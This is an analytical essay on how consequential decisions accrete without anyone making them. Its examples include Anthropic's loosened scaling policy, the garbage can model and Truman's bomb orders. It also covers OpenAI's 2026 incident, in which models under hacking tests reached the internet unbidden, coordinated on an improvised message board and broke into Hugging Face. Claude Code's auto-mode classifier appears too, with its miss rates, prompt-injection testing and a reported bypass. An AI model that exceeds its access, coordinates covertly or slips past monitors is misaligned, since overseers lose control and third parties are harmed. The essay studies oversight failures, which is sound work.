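Some of the smaller edits resemble Vaughan's cycle more closely than the big rewrite does. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It reviewed this and a few other lapses, concluded that they posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, eight days before it announced its ASL-3 protections, it changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded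 only those working for a state.

Anthropic published both edits, and the longer interval may well have produced better tests, as the company argued. Its staff had set the original deadline before they had much experience with such testing. But a reader who saw only one announcement at a time would have found each change minor, and Anthropic itself called the May 2025 change "minor".

### The argument over version 3.0

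Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the new version when announcing it. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments, especially the US government, had moved slowly on safety. And a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for the most capable models. Futurism cites an interview with TIME in which Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

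Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, has defended it at greater length. He thinks the old policy worked where its goals were demanding but achievable. For example, it got many teams to cooperate on blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts they would have done this as well without the policy. He considered the later goals unachievable because he saw no plausible way to protect models from the strongest states within two years or so without a pause that might last for years.

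He also says the prospect of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He doesn't believe anyone made an unreasonable call, but he wanted to remove the pressure before someone did.

Karnofsky disagrees that a pause by one company would have raised the alarm. He thinks there is a long "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. A company that stopped then would look foolish, and some competitors would welcome the opportunity. He always regarded the 2023 policy as a first attempt, and he wants people to judge revisions on their merits instead of assuming that a looser rule is a betrayal.

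Critics reply that this isn't how Anthropic presented the policy. Many people understood the pause as a promise, and some critics say that the company's staff had described it to them as binding. They argue that a company that can rewrite its conditions whenever they become inconvenient has not committed itself to anything. Karnofsky admits that Anthropic bears responsibility for the impression that the pause was a promise. But he denies that revising the policy was easy, and points out that it had always contained an exception for reckless competitors.

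Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but liked it more as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a pledge it will not keep. They still think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pledge. If Anthropic reports that the risk is too high but defends the release, that will attract less attention than a pause would. Anthropic also sets its own goals and, in most cases, judges its own progress.

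Chris Painter is a director at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he welcomes the public reports but worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

Karnofsky's point about pressure is his best one, because a company that must stop when it finds danger has a reason not to find it. But that is at least as good a reason to have someone else measure the danger as it is to drop the requirement to stop. Anthropic has moved slightly toward outside measurement. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report, although version 3.2 lets the trust request an outside review.

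Anthropic made the change deliberately, whether or not it was wise. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before the company announced it, and he takes significant responsibility for the result. The company had also considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. People with authority made the choice at an identifiable moment, after considering alternatives and knowing that they were giving up the pause.

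### Loosening across the industry

The wider retreat is harder to attribute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine companies, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. One of the seven outside reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework still received the highest grade, a B-minus.

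The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers also relied largely on public documents and the companies' own survey answers. These are good evidence of how the promises changed, but they can't establish that the protections on any particular model became weaker.

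The companies' texts support the finding to different degrees. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025 but still wrote that its recommended security levels would be effective only if the entire field applied them. It also kept the option of lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker protection. The Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that the company had effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause.

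Meta's February 2025 framework made the comparison part of the threshold. A model counted as a critical risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Each comparable model a rival released made this condition harder to meet, even if Meta's own model was no less dangerous. Meta has since published a more detailed framework. The reviewers praised its analysis of threats but thought that it too had backed away from pausing.

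The relevant OpenAI text is the "Marginal risk" section of its *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 document with the four conditions. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The same day, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. For chemical and biological weapons, the *Frontier Governance Framework* compares the help a model gives beginners with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. This baseline is fixed, so a rival's release of a dangerous model in 2026 does not make OpenAI's next model look safer.

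The competitor clause may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that by the end of September the company was also working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

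Each company chose its own wording, so each clause was at least partly deliberate. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024; Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their texts in February 2025; and OpenAI followed in April. Companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish frameworks by February 2025, which would explain much of the timing even if none of them copied another.

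The industry as a whole never decided whether a promise to pause should depend on what competitors do. No body with authority over all these companies considered the question, though governments could have. California and New York now require developers to publish safety frameworks but let them choose most of the contents. Anthropic cites slow government action as one of its reasons for promising less.

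## Organisations in which no one holds the whole decision

A government department or a company, unlike an industry, has people in charge, but they can still find that none of them made a particular important decision.

Carol Weiss, a sociologist at Harvard, and her colleagues interviewed 155 officials in senior posts at federal, state and local mental health agencies in the United States to find out whether they used social science research. Many balked at the idea that they made decisions at all.

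In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), Weiss reported that officials seldom looked up a study to settle a question. Instead, ideas from research gradually entered their thinking over the years. Policy built up in a similar way, through many small acts with no recognised moment of choice. Weiss called this *decision accretion*.

The officials answered this way because many offices had a say in anything complicated. People in each could propose, revise or veto, so nobody felt that the outcome was theirs. Federal, state and local agencies also shared authority over the same services. The work itself came in small pieces, such as writing a memo, answering an inquiry or editing a draft regulation, and each seemed to have only minor consequences. Over time these acts ruled out most of the alternatives.

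In a 1982 article, Weiss listed other ways an agency can arrive at a policy without deciding on one. Officials follow custom, or improvise when something new comes up. Offices adjust to what other offices are doing, bargain with them, or counter a rival's move. Someone with a favourite solution finds a problem for it to solve. Policy can also be a by-product of a choice about something else, as when rules on which treatments the government will pay for end up determining where patients live.

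Self-interest could have influenced these answers, but Weiss was not investigating a failure, and people in senior posts don't usually play down their own importance to an outside researcher. A bigger limitation is that control over American mental health policy was divided among so many bodies. In an agency with one director and one budget, fewer people could honestly have given the same answer.

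In the agencies Weiss describes, often nobody with authority had chosen the whole course, however conscientiously each official worked. Weiss's *Evaluation for Decisions* reports that people who evaluate public programmes expect their findings to feed into a decision and are often disappointed. The way these agencies worked may explain why, since some evaluators were probably waiting for a meeting to decide the whole course when no such meeting was going to take place.

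### A computer model of choices that solve nothing

Weiss's officials were working on the policies that emerged, but Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, described organisations that make choices without addressing the relevant problems. They had universities in mind, where goals are often unclear, nobody fully understands how the place works, and people come and go from meetings.

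Four streams flow more or less independently through such an organisation: problems, solutions, participants and *choice opportunities*. Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect a decision, such as when setting a budget or appointing someone. Some solutions exist before anyone needs them, and are "looking for issues to which they might be the answer". Each choice opportunity is a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

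The article included a computer program that simulates this over 20 periods.

1. In each of the first ten periods, one new choice and two new problems arrive. Ten participants are there throughout.
2. The program assigns each problem to one open choice, and each participant to one open choice. Not every problem or participant has access to every choice. Among those available, the program picks the one that was closest to completion at the end of the previous period.
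3. Each problem requires a fixed amount of energy, and a choice requires the total for all the problems now attached to it. The participants' energy, multiplied by a "solution coefficient" of 0.6, accumulates on the choice they are working on.
4. The organisation makes a choice as soon as the accumulated energy covers the requirement. This solves any problems still attached.

Suppose a committee has to choose a new office. Staff have complained about noise and about long commutes, and each complaint requires 2 units of energy, so the choice requires 4. By the end of March the members have put in 3. In April, the committee also has to write a policy on working from home. No problems are attached to the policy yet, so it requires no energy and is closer to completion than the choice of office. The program therefore moves both complaints to the policy. The office choice now requires 0 units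 and has 3, so the committee makes it at once, without dealing with noise or commuting.

Cohen and colleagues call this a decision by *flight*, because the problems had become detached from the choice before the organisation made it. In a decision by *oversight*, people make a new choice quickly while the problems are attached to other choices. Only a decision by *resolution*, in which people work on the problems until they solve them, matches the usual idea of what decisions are for.

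The simulation covered 81 types of organisation, one for each combination of four features with three settings each: how much energy the problems required, which choices each problem could reach, which choices each participant could reach, and how the participants' energy was distributed. It ran each type with four different orders of arrival, making 324 runs.

Resolution was the most common decision style only when problems could hardly move between choices or, in some cases, when the workload was light. Otherwise, flight and oversight predominated. Cohen and colleagues also found that important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones, though "important" here means only ranked high in the program. Problems that ranked low and arrived late were the least likely to be solved, especially under a heavy workload. According to *garbage can decision process*, an online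 guide from Managing Research Library, the results suggest why an organisation can keep making decisions without ever solving its problems.

The hosts of the podcast Talking About Organizations stress that the program was exploratory and that the article was far from an empirical study. The article did include the full FORTRAN code, so others could check it against the article's claims. In 2001 the political scientists Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts did so and found that they matched poorly. Solutions, one of the four streams, appear in the program only as a fixed coefficient of 0.6. Participants who have access to the same choices all follow the same rule, so they move together from one choice to the next, which is not what one would expect in an anarchic organisation. Olsen replied that the critics' idea of what a theory should be was too narrow.

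Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020) report two further criticisms, that the garbage can is more a metaphor than a model and that it leaves too little to chance. They rebuilt it with queues of problems, people and solutions that meet at random, and used the new version to compare arrangements such as expert staff, teams and approval by a supervisor.

These are serious criticisms, and the simulation can't show how often real organisations decide by flight or oversight. But it does show that people following simple rules can complete many choices without dealing with the problems that prompted them. When someone points to a meeting at which an organisation "decided" something, it helps to ask which problems the people there were considering.

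### Truman and the atomic bomb

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In his 1962 memoir, he described President Harry Truman's part in their use as one of noninterference, "a decision not to upset the existing plans". Truman had known almost nothing about the project before he became president on 12 April 1945, less than four months before the attack on Hiroshima. When he took office, the project employed more than 100,000 people, and American crews were already training to drop the bombs.

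The paperwork largely supports Groves. Historians have found no order signed by Truman to bomb Hiroshima. When he wrote "release when ready" on 31 July, he was approving a press statement. General Thomas Handy, the acting army chief of staff, issued the order to attack on 25 July. Groves had drafted it, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall had approved it. It listed four cities and directed the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready.

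So nobody had to go back to the president before the second attack, on 9 August. Officers on the island of Tinian brought it forward by two days because they expected bad weather. The crew bombed Nagasaki because they could not see Kokura, their primary target.

But Truman did make some choices. On 1 June James Byrnes, his representative on the committee that advised on the bomb, told him that the committee recommended using it against Japan without warning. By Byrnes's account, Truman reluctantly agreed that he could see no alternative. In late July he sided with Stimson, who wanted to spare Kyoto, against Groves, who wanted to bomb it. Both Truman and Stimson had critics to answer when they later wrote about these events. Truman wrote in his memoirs that the final decision had been his, and Stimson published an orderly account of the process in 1947, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*.

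The historian Alex Wellerstein complicates both versions. In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), he argues that Truman probably left the discussion of Kyoto believing that the bomb would hit a military base, and did not realise that Hiroshima was a city full of civilians. Truman wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. If Wellerstein is right, Truman made a real decision with an alternative in view, but he thought the choice was between a city and a base when both targets were cities. This is an inference about what Truman understood, and people also write diaries to justify themselves. Even without it, the bombing was only partly decided, because subordinates planned a series of attacks and Truman let the plan proceed.

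That changed on 10 August. Groves told Marshall in a memo that the next bomb would be ready to drop in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he didn't like killing "all those kids". Japan's offer to surrender had also arrived that morning, which gave Truman a diplomatic reason to wait.

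Until 10 August, the atomic bombing would continue unless Truman stopped it. That day, with the third bomb still a week away, one handwritten sentence returned the decision to him, and no more bombs could be dropped unless he ordered it. He had not given up the weapon, and on 14 August he told a British diplomat that he might have to use one on Tokyo.

### OpenAI's research environment in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI reversed its own default for how much internet access its models should have during training and testing. In July, without being told to, models that the company was testing for hacking skills got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity.

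OpenAI gave its fullest account on 26 August, in a technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Several groups of staff had seen part of the trouble before the break-in. Some knew that agents working on separate tasks were using an internal server as an improvised message board.

| Date | Who | What they saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders of the response in July were unaware of the message board |
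| 27 June | On-call responders | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a hacking test and the message board | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 to 7 July | Security staff and incident leaders | A crashed server, and signs that agents had taken control of it | They repaired the server, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 and 20 July | Security staff | Unusual account activity, then evidence of a link to Hugging Face | They stopped the hacking tests, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July |

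The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, less than a week after the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the advice of 27 June. The responders who gave that advice were making a decision about one test, and OpenAI doesn't suggest that anyone had asked them whether agents should be able to reach shared servers at all.

The restart on 7 July closely resembles what Cohen and colleagues called oversight. The people in charge dealt with a damaged server. Agents were also cooperating without permission, but this was a separate problem, and the staff who had noticed it were elsewhere in the company. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response were not aware of the message board or its significance. The repair erased the board as a side effect, and agents had built a new one by 8 July.

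### Who had set the earlier practices

Two of OpenAI's practices mattered most. First, internet access in the research environment varied by dataset or task. Some work was supposed to run without internet or tools, while other work had limited browsing or could install software. Second, OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out as it works), covered many of the main training runs and most of the coding that agents did for staff, but did not run on these hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

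OpenAI did not say in its August posts who had set either practice. In the technical report, it explained the network controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its "understanding of the threat at the time". That explanation is probably honest, but it doesn't identify a person, a committee or a date.

There is slightly more evidence about monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it "considered the highest-risk". Somebody must have ranked the kinds of work, so the monitors' coverage was at least partly decided. It remains unknown whether anyone with authority separately considered whether hacking tests could safely run without monitors. For internet access, the disclosures establish that people designed the controls for a purpose, but not whether anyone chose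 to let the rules vary from task to task or whether the variation built up as different teams needed different things.

Outside investigators could not find out. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and arranged conversations with staff. But the company asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The practices were already in place by then. The investigators wrote 91 pages on the models' behaviour.

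In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger TheZvi (2026) admired the METR and Redwood postmortem but found OpenAI's own report disappointing because he thought it lacked self-reflection, especially about the company's decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI had conceded that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and said it was still reviewing the practices behind them. It has put the repairs through its established safety oversight, which includes an internal advisory group and a board committee, but its description of the old research environment mentions neither body.

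A company can have innocent reasons for leaving out names. Accident investigators often do so to help staff speak freely, and a named engineer might have faced abuse for a setting that nobody had questioned. But OpenAI could have named a role or a committee without exposing anyone, which would have answered the question about authority.

### Two pauses and a general rule

The old practices turned out to be hard to abandon, so they were already commitments by the time anyone examined them. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

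On 18 August the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company attributed the slowdown partly to the incident and partly to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and the company expects them to pause the work if they can't. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Both changes would have helped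 the responders on 27 June, because they would have had to show that the test could safely continue.

Under the technical report of 26 August, high-risk work could not use the live internet, only a service that supplies stored pages. Other research could still fetch live pages with case-by-case approval.

On 20 September a model in a training run reached a public chatbot when it should have had only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect it if it did. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and attacked its own defences to find other gaps. Because the company had written its assumptions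 down, it could see at once which part of the argument had failed. In May, work had continued after a team watched agents reach the internet against the rules.

The September pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. On 23 October, OpenAI set out a general rule in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the company now trains all its most advanced models without live web access, and the models search a stored copy instead. The rule will stay until OpenAI has better safeguards. Complete isolation is not yet possible because staff still need some outside connections to run and watch the tests. OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found real flaws, which the company fixed, and it expects future models to find others.

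Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added further detail on 18 November and also covers the reviews a model must pass before release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now stops training automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

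The ban on live access was a decision, which the old arrangement may never have been. It has a date and covers all frontier training, and OpenAI adopted it after trying case-by-case approval. Marshall's note of 10 August 1945 also specified whose permission the next bomb would need, whereas OpenAI announced its pauses with the word "we". Outsiders therefore know when the company took back control of the question but not who did it.

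## Permissions and defaults: how agents came to act without asking

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI's own research environment. Agents that customers run on their own computers began under tighter rules and asked a person for approval before almost every step. During 2026, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, one of the best known, largely stopped asking.

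### How a coding agent asks permission

A user gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands in the shell, a text interface through which it can do nearly anything the user could do on that computer. In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most edits, shell commands and network connections, shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer.

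A user who tires of answering permission prompts can write an *allow-rule*, which lets a type of action through without a prompt. A rule for a code formatter permits one predictable program, but a rule for Python permits any Python script, including one that deletes the user's files. Under *full auto-approval*, the user approves nothing by hand during a session. The least restrictive way to do this is *bypass mode*, which runs almost everything without a check. The command that starts it contains the words "dangerously skip permissions", and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated environments.

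Prompts like these matter more as models do more. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only write replies, so a bad suggestion did nothing until a person acted on it. In March 2023 OpenAI began connecting it to tools, including a web browser. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", in which a model looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. Claude Code followed in February 2025.

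A *default* is the setting that applies when a user chooses nothing. Jeroen Vonk, a developer, had moved all his work to a less restrictive mode by June 2026, two months before Anthropic made that mode the default. He knew what it did and accepted the blame if it went wrong. But as he points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026), a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

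### What Anthropic measured in February 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but saw only single actions from agents built by other companies. Claude classified much of the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They interrupted about 9 per cent of turns (a *turn* lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

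The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Very long turns then became somewhat shorter. The researchers suggested this was partly because the number of users had doubled and partly because people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

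They interpret the results as a change in how people supervise agents. Beginners check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the rise in auto-approval reflects growing trust, and a law requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

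That is plausible, but interruptions could also rise even if people were paying less attention overall. Someone who has switched off the prompts can no longer refuse an action when it comes up, so interrupting is the main way left to stop it. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. The data also cannot show whether anyone was looking at the screen during the 91 per cent of turns without an interruption.

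The curve may also partly reflect who the experienced users are. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to skip approvals from the start. Anthropic's researchers also caution that manual approval was the default, which pushed beginners towards it, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The figures come from one company's product, used mostly for software, where people can test the result before they rely on it.

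### Trust or fatigue

Anthropic had another explanation for some of this behaviour, *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a flawless reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of them. Anthropic compared the approval rate with how often users reject the plans Claude proposes before it starts work, which is 39 per cent of the time. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the contrast at most suggests that they review commands less carefully.

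Users' own settings are better evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for the shell by June, and that this share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for languages such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who had written a shell rule had written a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

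Outside researchers found similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, which is evidence against the idea that people skip the check because they think nothing can go wrong. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and it can't show whether the loose habits or the knowledge of incidents came first.

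Permission prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and counted user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do.

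In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. They also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's instructions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Rules that people wrote in advance stopped even fewer of these actions than approving each action individually, which suggests that allow-rules may be a weak safeguard.

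The shift the February study found could reflect trust in some people and exhaustion in others. A company can't tell the two apart by counting how many people say yes.

### From preview to default

Anthropic introduced *auto mode* on 24 March 2026 as an opt-in preview for customers on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing default, which asked before every file edit and shell command, "purposefully conservative". It presented auto mode as a safer alternative to bypass mode but still advised people to use auto mode in isolated environments.

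In auto mode a second model, the classifier, takes the user's place.

1. Harmless actions, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the project folder.
2. Most other actions go to a quick filter that leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the classifier reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision.
4. When it blocks something, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

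The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it round.

In the first week of June, Anthropic extended the mode to other companies' cloud platforms. Claude Marketplaces, a site that tracks the product, dates its general availability there to 11 July. Anthropic's *Week 27* (2026), the release notes for 29 June to 3 July, included two smaller changes in a list headed "Other wins". Anthropic renamed the "default" permission mode "Manual", and agents running in the background would now upload their finished code and open a draft proposal to merge it "instead of stopping to ask". In contrast, another item in the list made Claude wait by default for the user to answer its questions, which previously could time out and let the work continue.

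On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that the switch took effect that day. Users who had pinned a different default kept it. Large companies still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change that within a month or so. On 22 October it announced that, the following week, auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans. By early December, terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan. Manual mode remains available and is still called "default" in the settings file.

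In March, Anthropic compared auto mode mainly with bypass mode. It wrote that auto mode was meant for people who were skipping the checks, and that for someone who carefully approved every action it was "arguably a regression". In August, Anthropic compared it with an average user clicking through prompts. Each comparison was fair to the people it described, but auto mode ended up as the default even for careful reviewers, whom Anthropic had advised not to switch to it for high-stakes work.

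### Whether auto mode is safer than clicking

For the August announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

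| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

If people and the classifier had both reviewed every command, the people would have caught only six that the classifier missed. At these rates, more dangerous commands would get through in auto mode than under manual review only if the agent attempted nearly eight times as many. Auto mode leads people to give agents more work, but Anthropic's own measure of the increase is about 25 per cent more proposed code changes among business users.

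The setting was artificial, though, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and may mostly have wanted to finish. A developer has more reason to read a command that would wipe her company's database, so 13.6 per cent is probably a poor estimate of the share she would catch. If she caught 95 per cent, five in every hundred dangerous commands would get past her, compared with eleven past the classifier.

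The fall in vigilance probably carries over better to real work. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the drop could come from testers who clicked through quickly and so reached more prompts, but psychologists have long known that people attend less to a warning they have seen many times.

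Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But a model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The classifier is worse at catching mistakes that agents make when trying to help. In March Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Someone who asks Claude to "clean up" a code proposal hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The quick filter alone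 missed fewer of these cases, but it also blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, against 0.4 per cent for the full system, so Anthropic accepted the extra misses.

For most users, who click by habit, the new default is very probably safer than the old one. Willison accepts this in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although he noticed the remaining 11 per cent and wanted more independent confirmation. The case is weaker for the October extension, because Anthropic says its published data are specifically about Claude Code. Software is also unusually easy to check, as Anthropic had warned in its February study, and a person whose agent handles email or bookings has no test suite to run afterwards.

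### Rehberger's warning and Anthropic's reply

In late 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger warned that AI companies were repeating the normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan described at NASA. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the central passages. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it isn't, especially if an attacker is involved. More and more systems let that output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so people lower their guard or drop human oversight altogether, confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

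Rehberger's main concern is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such scenarios ten times each against three of its models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. This is much better evidence than months of uneventful use, because someone was trying to break in, but it doesn't refute Rehberger's point. If 4 per cent of all possible scenarios would work, a random sample of 72 would miss all of them about one time in twenty, and real attackers don't choose at random. In bypass mode, the average success rate against the same models was only 0.09 per cent, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

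On 26 August, twelve days after the default changed, Rehberger reported that he had got an attack past auto mode in most of his runs, though he had done only a few. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied in substance that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort check and doesn't guarantee security.

That reply agrees with Anthropic's advice in its announcement to review high-stakes changes to live systems in person. It is harder to reconcile with the confidence of some of the company's staff. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison in a public interview that summer that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". A user who never opened the settings would have had no reason to wonder which description was right.

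The parallel with NASA is also incomplete. Users did depart from the rule that a person should check each action, and when they saw little harm, they departed from it further. But Anthropic then measured how badly the old check was working and replaced it, whereas NASA kept flying with the same booster joint.

### OpenAI's Codex and other agents

In its default mode, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands inside a *sandbox*, which restricts what a program can reach. It asks for a person's approval only before going outside the sandbox. Full Access mode removes both the sandbox and the approval requests.

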